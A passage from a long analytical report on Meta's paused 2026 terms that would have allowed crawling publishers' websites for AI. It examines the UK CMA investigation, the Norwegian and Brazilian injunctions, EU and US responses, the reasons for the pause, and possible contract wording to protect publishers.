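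Public support from ministers for the current investigation would be riskier. The CMA has to decide on the evidence whether Meta broke the law, and if a minister condemned the terms first, Meta could argue on appeal that the regulator had come under political pressure. Ministers could avoid this by defending the CMA's independence and powers without commenting on Meta, though Bamber might have wanted stronger support.

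### The case against acting quickly

Meta said there were "no grounds" for an investigation. A spokesperson said the company had "already committed" not to change its terms before consulting publishers and others, and welcomed the chance to explain its approach to the CMA. *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers' content for AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the statement from Reuters.

This is a good argument against interim measures, but a weaker one against investigating at all. Meta promised only to consult publishers, not to get their agreement, and the CMA is also looking at terms already in force.

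The case against designating Meta because of this dispute is stronger. Designation lasts five years and can lead to many rules for a whole area of a company's business. A clause that never took effect, and that Meta may rewrite, is weak evidence for such a large step. The CMA would need to show that Meta's power is entrenched across an activity such as social media, and TikTok's growth would complicate that as much as it would a dominance case.

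CCIA, a technology trade group whose members include Meta, has urged the CMA to show "restraint" with its new powers and to avoid "premature" intervention in markets such as AI. CCIA is an interested party, but its concern is reasonable, because a rule written for today's crawlers and chatbots could be out of date within a year or two. CCIA has also promoted a study arguing that the EU should deal with generative AI through traditional competition law instead of its newer rules for large platforms. The CMA took a similar approach when it used the 1998 Act against Meta.

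Companies also have a legitimate interest in stable rules. In its response to the draft guidance, Meta asked the CMA not to keep adding to or amending its requirements without "a material change of circumstances and proper consultation", and publishers could have made a similar request about Meta's contracts.

Waiting until spring would do publishers little harm as long as Meta holds the terms back. By then the CMA should have finished its first round of evidence, and Meta plans to have a revised text ready for discussion in early 2027. The CMA's board could then judge Meta partly by what the company proposes after hearing the objections.

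The risk is that Meta will set a new date sooner, with terms that publishers still find unacceptable. The CMA would then have to decide quickly whether to impose interim measures, because a fine years later would not remove the influence of publishers' articles from a model already trained on them. It would be better prepared to make that decision if it had used the pause to gather evidence on Meta's dominance.

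## Courts and governments outside the UK

On 28 October 2026, two days before the CMA opened its investigation, the Oslo District Court barred Meta from introducing the new Commercial Terms. A court in São Paulo issued a broader order on 3 November. Publishers complained to the European Commission, and two US senators wrote to Meta, but by early December neither the EU nor the US federal government had taken binding action against the company.

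### What a temporary injunction is

Both courts issued temporary injunctions, which are orders that apply while the parties wait for a full trial. Suppose a landowner is about to cut down an oak, and a neighbour says it stands on their side of the boundary. A trial might take a year, and the tree would be gone by then, so a judge can order the landowner to leave it alone until a court has decided where the boundary runs.

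A judge decides whether to grant a temporary order before knowing who is right, so the applicant must show that it has a good case and that waiting would cause real harm. Norway's Dispute Act normally requires a claim that is probably valid and a need for immediate protection, for example against substantial damage. A Norwegian judge must refuse the order if the harm to the other side would be clearly out of proportion to the applicant's interest. Brazilian judges look for a probable right and a danger in delay. US judges also weigh the public interest and expect the applicant to face harm that money could not repair.

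An injunction does not settle whether the conduct is legal. The judge may have had only a few days and written arguments to work with, which is not enough to define a market properly. A court that hears all the evidence can reach the opposite conclusion. Under Norwegian law, an applicant that wins an injunction and then loses the main case may have to compensate the other side for losses the injunction caused.

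Thomas Höppner, a German competition lawyer, told Nieman Lab that Meta's first delay might be a way to reduce the risk of injunctions, according to Colliander (2026), in *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta*. Courts may decide that a case is not urgent if the applicants have waited too long, but applicants who go to court early may be told that the harm is still weeks away. The Norwegian publishers applied early, within days of the delay, when the new date was still more than three weeks away.

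### The Oslo order

*Norske mediebedrifter tar Meta til retten* (Tomter and Aasen, 2026) named ten applicants: the public broadcaster NRK, the commercial broadcaster TV 2, the media groups Schibsted, Amedia, Polaris, Aller and Mentor Medier, the business daily DN, the news agency NTB and the local newspaper Hordaland Folkeblad. The media association MBL coordinated the case.

Buchanan, reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that 180 media companies requested the injunction. That figure most likely counts the companies behind the ten names, though the Associated Press did not explain it. Several of the ten are groups that own many newspapers, Amedia alone around a hundred, and they often run each title as a separate company.

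The applicants argued that Meta was abusing a dominant position. Tomter and Aasen asked NRK's legal director, Olav Nyhus, why the broadcaster could not end its agreement with Facebook and Instagram. He replied that NRK has a duty to reach the public and that the media had come to depend on these platforms to do it. He added that NRK manages other people's rights on its own website.

The agency NTB does not post directly on Facebook or Instagram, but its customers do, and Colliander reported that they can publish its material there. NTB therefore could not have protected its reports by closing an account, so of the ten, it had the best answer to Meta's argument that publishers who disliked the terms could leave.

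The court ruled the day after NRK reported the application. Press reports do not establish whether the court heard Meta first. Norwegian courts can decide without an oral hearing when delay would be dangerous. The Oslo court did so in Oslo tingrett (2025), a case about a plan to kill up to 12 wolves. It granted an injunction within a day without hearing the government, then ruled again later. The speed of the Meta order suggests there was no full hearing, although the court may have asked Meta for a written reply.

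If the court decided without a hearing, Meta could demand one afterwards. Another Norwegian court followed this procedure in Follo og Nordre Østfold tingrett (2023), a dispute with a conservation group over building a farm road.

Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, who chairs MBL, said in a statement quoted by Buchanan that the court had agreed with the publishers on both main points, that Meta was dominant in the market concerned and that the new terms were "unreasonable". Vindfeld was speaking for the winning side, and much of the Norwegian coverage also came from that side, since NRK and NTB were both applicants. They had no obvious reason to misreport the result, but Vindfeld's words may make the findings sound more final than they were, because at this stage an applicant normally needs to show only that its claim is probably valid.

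The court also had to find a risk of harm. It considered that the media companies could lose control over their own content (Skipperø, 2026, *Oslo tingrett sa nei til Meta*). This is a sensible reason to act before a trial, because a publisher can't retrieve its articles once another company has copied and used them. The court ordered Meta to pay 1.2 million kroner in legal costs, somewhat over $100,000.

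ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026) quotes the order's central sentence, which forbids Meta Platforms Ireland, the group's European subsidiary, from implementing the change to "Meta's commercial terms" until a court has finally decided whether the change is legal. The decision is final once it can no longer be appealed, and reaching that point could take years.

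That sentence covers the Commercial Terms but does not mention the Self-Serve Ad Terms or the other two contracts that Meta later paused. It is also unclear from the sentence how far the order helps businesses that did not go to court. MBL said the terms could reach any Norwegian company with a Facebook or Instagram page. An injunction normally protects only those who asked for it, so a bakery in Bergen would benefit if Meta kept the old terms for the whole country, but might be unable to enforce the order.

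Meta's spokesperson responded that the company wanted to do this "the right way". *Metas halsgrep om norsk media løsner* (Trampe, 2026), a column in a Norwegian technology magazine, took this to mean that Meta was complying. Trampe, an adviser at a think tank, welcomed the ruling as evidence that Norwegian courts can restrain a large technology company, but thought it had reduced Meta's power over the press only slightly.

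In 2023, Meta itself asked this court for a temporary injunction to stop Norway's data protection authority from enforcing an emergency ban on behavioural advertising, and lost, as IAPP (2023) reported.

The usual time limit for an appeal in Norway is one month. An appeal court can suspend an injunction while it considers the case, as the appeal judges Andreassen, Sørli and Fosmark (2024) did when the government appealed against an order won by Greenpeace and a youth environmental group. No appeal by Meta or later hearing had become public by early December. Meta had little to gain from either once it had paused the terms everywhere.

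### The São Paulo order

In Brazil, the National Association of Newspapers (ANJ) and the associations for broadcasters (ABERT) and magazine publishers (ANER) went to court together on behalf of their members. Judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem of São Paulo's 44th Civil Court granted their request on 3 November, according to *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (Gama, 2026), an article on ANJ's website.

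The order has three parts:

- It suspends part of the new Commercial Terms.
- It forbids Meta to collect or use the members' content without authorisation, including to develop and train AI systems.
- It requires Meta to keep the members' accounts, pages and tools fully working, with no blocks, restrictions or penalties for refusing the terms.

The third part let Brazilian publishers refuse crawling and keep their pages, which is what the News/Media Alliance had been asking for in the United States. In the bargaining example, the regional newspaper could then refuse crawling, keep the $250,000 from its accounts, and hold out for a fee.

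The second part may be the most far-reaching. The Oslo order kept the old contract in place but did not stop Meta's crawlers from continuing to visit Norwegian news sites. If Gama's summary is accurate, the Brazilian order also restricts crawling that Meta was doing without relying on any contract. Meta might reply that publishers authorise the visits by leaving their pages open in robots.txt. The judge appears to have expected more, since he stressed that copyright owners must authorise the copying and commercial use of their work.

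He found signs of copyright infringement and contractual abuse. Brazilian copyright law requires the owner's prior, express permission to reproduce a work and has no general fair use exception, so the applicants did not face the uncertainty that American publishers do. Pires (2026), in *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos*, explained that the suspended clause belonged to a standard contract and made keeping a social media account conditional on authorising data collection. Under Brazil's civil code, if a party must take or leave a contract it did not write, unclear clauses count in its favour and it cannot validly give up in advance certain rights that go with the deal.

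ANJ's president, Marcelo Rech, described the ruling as a limit on the abuse of economic power. But the grounds Gama reports do not include a finding that Meta is dominant. The Brazilian publishers may therefore have had an easier case than the Norwegians, who had to persuade a judge about Meta's market position.

Meta must pay 1 million reais a day if it disobeys the court, up to a total of 100 million. The daily fine is a little under $200,000, and the maximum is less than Meta earned in an average hour of 2025. A company that size could treat the fine as a business expense. But openly defying a court would have other consequences, and a judge can usually raise a fine that isn't working.

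Gama presents the order as the first in the world that a coalition of media associations has won against the terms, though the Norwegian companies had won theirs six days earlier. The Brazilian order lasts until the final judgment in the case. Jornal Económico's *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA* (2026) also describes it as precautionary and not final, citing the news agency AFP, which had seen the decision. No ruling on an appeal had become public by early December.

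Brazil's data protection authority had already suspended a Meta privacy policy in July 2024 that let the company train AI on Brazilians' public posts. It lifted the suspension about two months later, after Meta agreed to explain the training to users more clearly and make it easier for them to object. The São Paulo case could end similarly, with Meta keeping a version of the crawling clause that publishers can refuse.

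### Complaints and possible rules in the European Union

The EU's Digital Markets Act seems to fit the publishers' complaint. It sets duties for gatekeepers, large platforms that businesses need in order to reach customers. The European Commission designated Meta as a gatekeeper in 2023 for several services, including Facebook and Instagram. Under Article 6(12), a gatekeeper must give business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory general conditions of access to its app stores, search engines and social networks.

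The Act's introduction describes conditions as unfair if they create an imbalance between the rights and obligations of business users, or give the gatekeeper an advantage out of proportion to the service it provides. Publishers could argue that a Facebook page is worth much less than a permanent right to use everything on a newspaper's website. They would not have to define a market or prove dominance, because the gatekeeper designation takes the place of both.

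Meta could answer, as it might to the CMA, that the page is free and that its crawlers obey robots.txt. It could also say that crawling is unrelated to access to a social network, but that would be hard to defend because Meta told business users who disagreed with the terms to stop using its products.

Article 6(12) does not cover advertising services, although the Commission has also designated Meta's advertising business. It would therefore apply more clearly to the Commercial Terms than to the Self-Serve Ad Terms.

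Another rule, in Article 6(2), forbids gatekeepers from using business users' non-public data to compete with them. It would probably help publishers less, because it covers data that businesses provide or generate by using the platform, such as figures on how their adverts perform. A newspaper publishes its articles on its own website, and most of them are public anyway.

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and can order interim measures in urgent cases, but it can be slow. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million, 13 months after opening a case about how the company asked Facebook and Instagram users to consent to combining their personal data. Publishers can also rely on the Act in national courts, which might have been faster.

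#### The complaints to regulators

German publishers' associations wanted regulators to stop the terms before they took effect. Abu-Fadel lists them among the European organisations that contacted regulators, along with the European Publishers Council and several pan-European press bodies. The Movement for an Open Web had also complained to the Commission.

According to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026), the Commission received a formal competition complaint on 22 October and was going to assess it. The article attributes this to a UK minister speaking in the House of Lords and does not name the complainant. Under ordinary EU competition law, the Commission must give a formal complainant reasons if it rejects the complaint. It does not have to give reasons to someone who reports a breach of the Digital Markets Act, and it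 may decide not to follow up on the report.

The Commission welcomed Meta's delay to 20 November but did not rule on whether the terms were lawful, and its statement placed no obligation on Meta. A formal complaint does not by itself open an investigation, and by early December the Commission had announced no formal case about the terms under either law.

The German publishers had a strong argument under German law. Since 2021 the Bundeskartellamt, which brought the Facebook data case, has had extra powers over companies of "paramount significance" across markets, and it gave Meta that status in 2022. It can forbid such a company from demanding data or rights that are not strictly necessary for displaying another firm's offerings. Meta does not need a newspaper's whole archive to show the paper's posts on Facebook. The Bundeskartellamt had not publicly opened a case on the terms by early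 December either.

The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation also covers platforms' contracts. It requires platforms to write their terms in plain language, explain how the terms affect business users' intellectual property, and give at least 15 days' notice of most changes. Meta gave enough notice by announcing the 30 October change in early October. But the contract did not define "associated with" or call the permission to use website content a "licence". A court could treat a clause that breaks the rules on clarity as void, whether or not Meta is dominant.

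Meta could dispute whether the regulation covers a newspaper's Facebook page, since it applies to services that help businesses sell to consumers. But the regulation has been applied to Meta before. In June, the Danish competition authority, KFST (2026), dealt with a breach by Meta in a case involving a Facebook business page and Meta's commercial terms. The regulation's future is uncertain, however, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing it.

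European authorities have moved quickly against Meta's business terms before. In October 2025 Meta announced a change that would keep rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp's service for businesses from January 2026. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change, and the European Commission opened a case. Both used ordinary competition law. The crawling terms might have led to a similar order if Meta had kept to its dates. But Meta postponed the terms once and then dropped the date, so the authorities had much less reason to hurry.

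### Letters in the United States

Meta's American critics mostly wrote letters. On 22 October, Danielle Coffey, chief executive of the News/Media Alliance, sent one asking Zuckerberg to reply by 26 October. She accused Meta of abusing its market position and argued that free access to articles could undermine publishers' licensing market. WAN-IFRA, which has more than 20,000 members in 120 countries, wrote to Meta the same day.

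Coffey told Digiday that if Zuckerberg did not answer, "we're going to start having to make some decisions". This sounded like a threat to sue, although she did not say so. The day after the letter, Meta moved the date to 20 November.

Senators Schiff and Blackburn wrote to Meta asking it to withdraw the terms. In 2025 both had sponsored the TRAIN Act, a bill that would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained a model on their work. The senators' letters did not oblige Meta to do anything. A Senate committee can compel a company to hand over documents, but an individual senator cannot.

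No publisher appears to have sued Meta over the terms in a US court. The simplest explanation is that the terms never took effect, so a publisher would have struggled to show actual or imminent harm. US law is also less favourable to publishers than European law. It mainly restricts how a company gains or keeps monopoly power, and generally lets a monopolist demand harsh terms. In 2004 the Supreme Court said that charging monopoly prices was not in itself unlawful. On its own, the Norwegian publishers' argument that a dominant company had imposed unreasonable terms on its customers would have had little support in US law.

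An American publisher would need a different argument, such as the one Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, made when it sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. Penske argued that Google was using its power in search to make publishers supply content for a separate AI product. A publisher could argue something similar about Meta and Facebook pages, but it would first have to show that Meta has monopoly power, which the US government failed to prove in November 2025. A copyright claim would be more straightforward if Meta copied articles, though it would raise the unsettled question of fair use.

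### How the four routes compare

| | Norway | Brazil | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Ten media companies and groups | Three media associations | Publishers' associations and campaigners | Trade bodies and two senators |
| Legal ground | Abuse of a dominant position | Copyright and contractual abuse | Competition law; the Digital Markets Act is also available | None tested in court |
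| Time from Nieman Lab's first report | 13 days to an injunction | 19 days to an injunction | No formal case by early December | Letters within two weeks or so; no known lawsuit |
| Binding on Meta? | Yes, until a final judgment | Yes, until a final judgment, with a daily fine | No | No |

Courts were faster partly because a judge must grant or refuse an urgent application, whereas the Commission can spend months deciding whether to open a case. The publishers in Norway and Brazil also chose their own timing and arguments, but they had to pay lawyers and risk losing, which is easier for a national broadcaster or a trade association than for a weekly village newspaper.

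A Commission decision under the Digital Markets Act would take longer than an order from the Oslo or São Paulo courts, which can protect publishers in their own countries, but it could change the terms in all 27 EU member states. It could also set a rule for later versions of the contract, which a court order against one proposed change may not do.

The courts may have contributed to the pause, but Meta had already postponed the terms on 23 October, before any court had ruled, when it faced only complaints, letters and bad publicity. Jornal de Brasília's *Meta suspende novos termos comerciais após críticas da imprensa global* (2026) links the pause to criticism from the world's press in its headline, and also to the Brazilian ruling two days earlier. Meta said it wanted time to consult. Both explanations may be true, since a company facing court orders in two countries and an investigation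 in a third has good reason to avoid keeping a different contract for each.

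## What the pause changes and what it leaves in force

By early December, court orders in Norway and Brazil prevented Meta from introducing the new terms there. Elsewhere, Meta could bring them back after giving notice, because it had paused them without promising to drop them.

### A pause without a date

On 23 October, Meta moved the start of its new terms to a later fixed date. Publishers still had a deadline, because the terms would take effect on that date unless Meta acted again. If a company instead pauses new terms without setting a date, the old contract continues until the company acts. If it withdraws them, it abandons that text but can write another one later. A binding commitment goes further, because the company would face legal consequences for breaking it. Meta could make one by giving the CMA a formal promise or by adding a clause to its contract.

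In its notice of 5 November, Meta wrote that the updates "are now paused" and that "in the meantime, our existing terms remain in effect", according to Tameez. It did not say when the pause would end. The words "in the meantime" suggest that Meta still expected to replace the existing terms. Meta also took down the preview, which looked more like a withdrawal, but it said on 18 November that it would revise the proposal and discuss it again, as 日本時事新聞 reported. The News/Media Alliance and both US senators had asked Meta to withdraw the terms, so they got less than they wanted.

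Andy Stone wrote that Meta did "not plan" to change its policies without a full consultation, which is not a binding commitment.

The pause still helped publishers. The new terms had been due to take effect automatically, and a newspaper had to decide by 20 November whether to stay on Facebook. After the pause on 5 November, the old terms would continue unless Meta acted.

Theo Bamber of the NMA had called the first delay "a pause not a solution". That description fits the notice of 5 November better, because in October Meta had only moved the deadline. The Norwegian media association MBL was also dissatisfied with the postponement, Ortutay and Ciobanu reported. The Movement for an Open Web, by contrast, called Meta's move and the CMA's investigation a "significant win", though the Movement's Tim Cowen warned that large technology companies would keep trying this sort of thing unless regulators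 quickly made clear that it was unacceptable.

### Why Meta paused

Meta's explanation changed over four weeks. When it first moved the date, it wanted more time to explain the terms to publishers and others, according to Abu-Fadel, which implied that publishers had misunderstood the text. On 28 October Stone wrote that Meta had "heard publishers' feedback". On 18 November the company said it had paused the terms because publishers and others were worried about how the terms would apply to its crawlers. It promised to review the wording, now treating the text itself as something it might need to change.

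Others credited regulators or the courts. The order of events rules out some of these explanations for the first delay, but does not show which of the rest mattered most.

| Possible cause | Before the delay of 23 October | Before Stone's post of 28 October | Before the notice of 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers' protests | Public statements from 16 October; letters on 22 October | Continuing | Continuing |
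| The CMA | Letter to Meta on 19 October; meeting planned for 21 October | Still examining the terms | Formal investigation from 30 October |
| The Norwegian case | Not yet public | Application public on 27 October; order on the 28th | Order in force |
| The Brazilian order | No | No | Issued on 3 November |
| US senators' letters | No | Schiff's letter public on 27 October | Both letters sent |

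The CMA probably influenced the first delay. When it announced its investigation, it said Meta had moved the date "following active engagement with the CMA". The CMA knew what it had said to Meta, and the delay came two days after the planned meeting, though "following" may mean only "after", and a regulator has some interest in taking credit. *Meta delays business terms update over data scraping concerns* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Reuters, also links the delay to regulators in the EU and the UK who wanted clarity about the terms. The European Commission confirmed that it had discussed the terms with Meta.

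The Norwegian order cannot have caused the first delay and may not have prompted Stone's promise to consult publishers. Both came on the same day, and Tameez places the order after the promise. Even if that is right, Meta may have been reacting to the application, which was already public. Trampe described Meta as giving way to the court. His account fits Norway, where Meta had to obey, but does not explain why the company paused four contracts worldwide when the central sentence of the order covered only one.

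Political pressure probably added to Meta's difficulties without starting them. The US senators wrote after the first delay. In Britain, Baroness Fleet criticised the terms at the Lords hearing on 20 October, but the regulator she was urging to act had already written to Meta.

The publishers' protest is the only explanation that fits every step, beginning with Meta's removal of the word "train" on 16 October. It also helped bring about most of the other possible causes, since publishers complained to the CMA, went to court in Oslo and São Paulo, and lobbied politicians. So the protest was probably necessary for the pause. It is less clear whether it would have been enough without the regulators and judges, who could impose burdens on Meta that publishers could not.

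Outsiders cannot know how Meta's executives weighed these pressures, what the CMA told them in private, or whether the company's lawyers expected to lose in more countries. Large advertisers may have complained privately to their account managers. Meta may also have decided that it did not need the new permission enough to fight for it, since it could keep crawling without it.

### The contracts that still apply

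A business that does not advertise is still bound by the Commercial Terms of March 2024, which have no crawling clause. The pause also keeps in force their narrower wording on what businesses post on Meta's platforms. Rijo (2026) compares the two versions in *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI*. The March 2024 terms require a business to secure the rights Meta needs to "display, distribute and deliver" its posts within Meta's products. The October text added the right to "create derivative works", such as translations, and let Meta use posts to develop and improve its products.

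Critics paid little attention to this change, but it would have affected newspapers that post whole articles on Facebook. The practical difference may be small, because Meta can already train AI on its users' public posts.

The existing terms also give Meta a way to introduce the next version. Under a clause archived in ConductAtlas' *Policy updates binding on continued use* (2026), a business that keeps using Meta's products "after any notice of an update" agrees to the terms. Under another, in ConductAtlas' *Stop use option on disagreement with updates*, businesses that disagree must stop using the products. ConductAtlas found that 284 of the 343 platforms it tracks treat continued use as acceptance.

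Meta would find it hard to argue that a newspaper accepted the October terms by posting on Facebook after receiving the notice, because it later told users that the update had not taken effect and that the old terms still applied. The clause that treats continued use as acceptance will matter when Meta gives its next notice. Meta has promised users time to review the new terms, but unless it also adds an opt-out, a newspaper that dislikes them will again have to accept them or leave.

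#### A newspaper that does not advertise

The local weekly in the earlier example posts links on Facebook and has never bought an advert there. Because Meta paused the terms, the weekly's position is the same as in September, and it has not given Meta permission to crawl its website.

Meta's crawlers can still visit websites during the pause. Kubicki (2026), in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*, pointed out that a website with no rule for Meta-ExternalAgent in its robots.txt file already lets that crawler in. If the weekly doesn't want Meta to train AI on its public articles, its editor still has to add a rule blocking the crawler.

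#### A newspaper that advertises

A regional daily that uses Ads Manager to promote a trial subscription comes under the Self-Serve Ad Terms. The version in force is dated 22 August 2025. Kubicki wrote that these terms let Meta crawl advertisers' "domains and URLs". A domain normally means a whole website, so a daily that advertises one subscription page may have given Meta permission to crawl its entire archive.

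Southern reported that the existing ad terms allow this crawling "including for training". Kubicki's article does not independently confirm this, because it does not mention training in the older terms and takes its comparison of the contracts from Southern's publication, Search Engine Journal. If Southern is right, the daily has already given Meta much of what publishers were trying to withhold in October.

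The daily can still block Meta-ExternalAgent, and Meta says it will respect the block. But it is still unsettled, as it was in October, whether a permission in the contract overrides a refusal in robots.txt. The daily could stop advertising and tell Meta it no longer gives permission. This might help with future visits, but it would not undo any training Meta had already done, and the daily would lose a way to find subscribers.

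The News/Media Alliance may have helped its members somewhat with its October letter. The Alliance objected to the new Commercial Terms and did not mention the older ad terms, but it also told Meta that the company had no right to use members' content for any purpose without their express written permission. Meta could reply that the daily gave such permission when it accepted the ad terms online. The daily could answer that the letter withdrew that permission, at least for later visits.

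The court orders protect advertisers unevenly. The Oslo order stops Meta from changing its Commercial Terms, so it does not affect the existing ad terms. The São Paulo order may help more because it forbids Meta to collect the members' content without authorisation, although Meta could argue that an advertiser has authorised the collection. The UK CMA's investigation covers both existing and proposed terms, so it may eventually deal with the daily's problem.

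If the two newspapers belong to the same company and a central marketing team buys adverts for both, Meta might treat the weekly as an advertiser too. Either way, the pause gives more protection to newspapers that don't buy adverts from Meta than to those that do.

### The consultation

Meta's plan of 18 November, as 日本時事新聞 described it, has three stages:

| Stage | What Meta plans to do | Who takes part | When |
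|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Identify the main objections; explain its crawlers and the products it wants the terms for | News organisations in various countries and regions; international trade bodies | Already under way; expected to last some months |
| Review | Reconsider the original wording | Meta | No separate dates |
| Further talks | Discuss a revised text and prepare a document explaining it | News organisations, other interested parties and regulators | Early 2027 |

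If the first conversations last "some months" from mid-November, Meta will have little time to rewrite the terms before it presents them in early 2027. It may start drafting during those conversations, or the third stage may be delayed. Meta warned that the process could take several months.

Shops and small websites are not among the participants in the first stage, although the crawling clause would have applied to them too. Stephen Beale, who first published the clause, runs a fan website and has no obvious place in talks between Meta and international news bodies. He may have to wait for the third stage, by which time Meta will presumably have settled most of the wording.

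Regulators also join at the third stage, but the CMA doesn't have to wait until then. It plans to gather evidence from Meta until January, while Meta reviews the text, so it could learn what Meta wants the permission for before publishers see the new draft.

The News/Media Alliance had asked for talks on which products would use publishers' content, how publishers could opt in, which crawlers Meta would send, and how Meta would respect robots.txt, registration walls and paywalls. Meta's plan covers the products and how the crawlers work. Meta has restated that it follows robots.txt, but it has not said whether the revised contract will include that promise or a separate opt-in.

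### What the Norwegian publishers want

Randi S. Øgrey, MBL's chief executive, listed three demands in a statement that Ortutay and Ciobanu reported:

- Meta should promise in the new terms to respect publishers' reservations against scraping.
- It should use journalism in AI products only under separate, voluntary agreements, and pay for it.
- It should not marginalise publishers on its social platforms if they refuse the new terms.

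Meta says it wants accurate product information for adverts and recommendations. Fairly simple wording would give the publishers much of what they want and still let Meta get that information.

#### Respecting reservations

The contract could say:

> Meta and anyone crawling for it will use only published crawler names. They will obey a website's robots.txt file even where these terms would otherwise permit access.

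This would turn Meta's public assurance into a contractual duty and stop a contractor from visiting under an unknown name. Meta would lose little product information, because a shop that wants accurate adverts has no reason to block the advertising crawler. A shop that blocks it anyway could upload its product list instead.

However, the Norwegian demand may cover more than robots.txt. Some publishers state their reservations in other ways, such as "NoAI" tags, which they add to a page's code to ask companies not to use the page for AI. Meta advises websites to use robots.txt instead. The contract could list every format that Meta agrees to recognise, so that publishers know which ones work.

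It would also need to deal with the crawlers that sometimes ignore robots.txt. An exception for checking links for malicious software seems reasonable. The harder case is Meta-ExternalFetcher, which opens a page when a user asks for it. Meta can compare this to a person opening the page in a browser, but if the user asked a chatbot to summarise an article, the publisher may lose the visit it wanted to protect. Meta does not need this exception to collect prices from shops, so it could leave the fetcher out of the commercial terms, though publishers would still have to negotiate over it separately.

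#### Paying for journalism

Meta's broadest words were "any content". It could replace them with a list:

> Meta may use the names, descriptions, pictures, prices and availability of goods and services on your website to keep adverts and listings accurate. These terms give Meta no right to use other content.

Under this wording, Meta could collect the price of boots from a shop and the price of a subscription from a newspaper, but not the newspaper's articles. It could take the name and price of walking boots from a review, but not the reviewer's opinion. Meta could even add permission to train its advertising systems on the listed information, and most publishers would have little reason to object.

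Stone also mentioned "content recommendations". Meta would not need the full text of articles for many of these, because its software already fetches a page's title, description and picture when someone shares a link.

This wording would prevent Meta from getting a free licence, but Meta could still claim that copyright law lets it use articles without permission. To meet the demand in full, Meta would have to promise not to use journalism in AI products without a separate paid agreement, even where the law might allow it.

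Meta would probably resist making that promise, because it would give up a possible fair use defence against every publisher with a Facebook page and get nothing obvious in return. But its stated reason for the terms concerns product information and does not prevent it from making the promise. The promise would not guarantee every newspaper a fee, because in a voluntary system Meta could choose not to buy.

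#### Protecting those who refuse

A publisher can be safe from punishment for refusing only if it can refuse and stay. The contract would therefore need a separate choice about crawling, as the News/Media Alliance proposed, and a clause such as:

> If an account's owner has refused crawling, Meta will not restrict the account, show its posts to fewer people or charge it more for advertising as a result.

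Meta could accept this without losing information from shops that want to share it. It might reasonably ask for an exception that lets it reject adverts that link to pages it cannot open.

The clause would be hard to enforce. Facebook often changes how it ranks posts, so a newspaper whose audience falls by a fifth cannot tell whether Meta is punishing it. Meta could make the promise easier to check by keeping each publisher's choice about crawling out of the data its ranking software uses, and letting an independent auditor confirm this.

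Meta says that letting Meta-WebIndexer visit a site makes it easier for its chatbot to cite the site and link to it. A newspaper that blocks this crawler should therefore expect fewer links from the chatbot, even if Meta doesn't punish it for refusing. The Norwegian demand concerns Meta's social platforms, so Meta could meet it without guaranteeing those links.

The terms need a separate sentence on registration walls and paywalls, because the October text let Meta create test accounts. Meta could agree to use only logins that a business gives it for testing. A shop could then provide a login so that Meta can check its members' prices, while a newspaper could decline to provide one.

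Meta would have to put the same protections in the Self-Serve Ad Terms, where it had also planned to add the wider October permission. If it changed only the Commercial Terms, a newspaper could lose most of these protections the first time it bought an advert.
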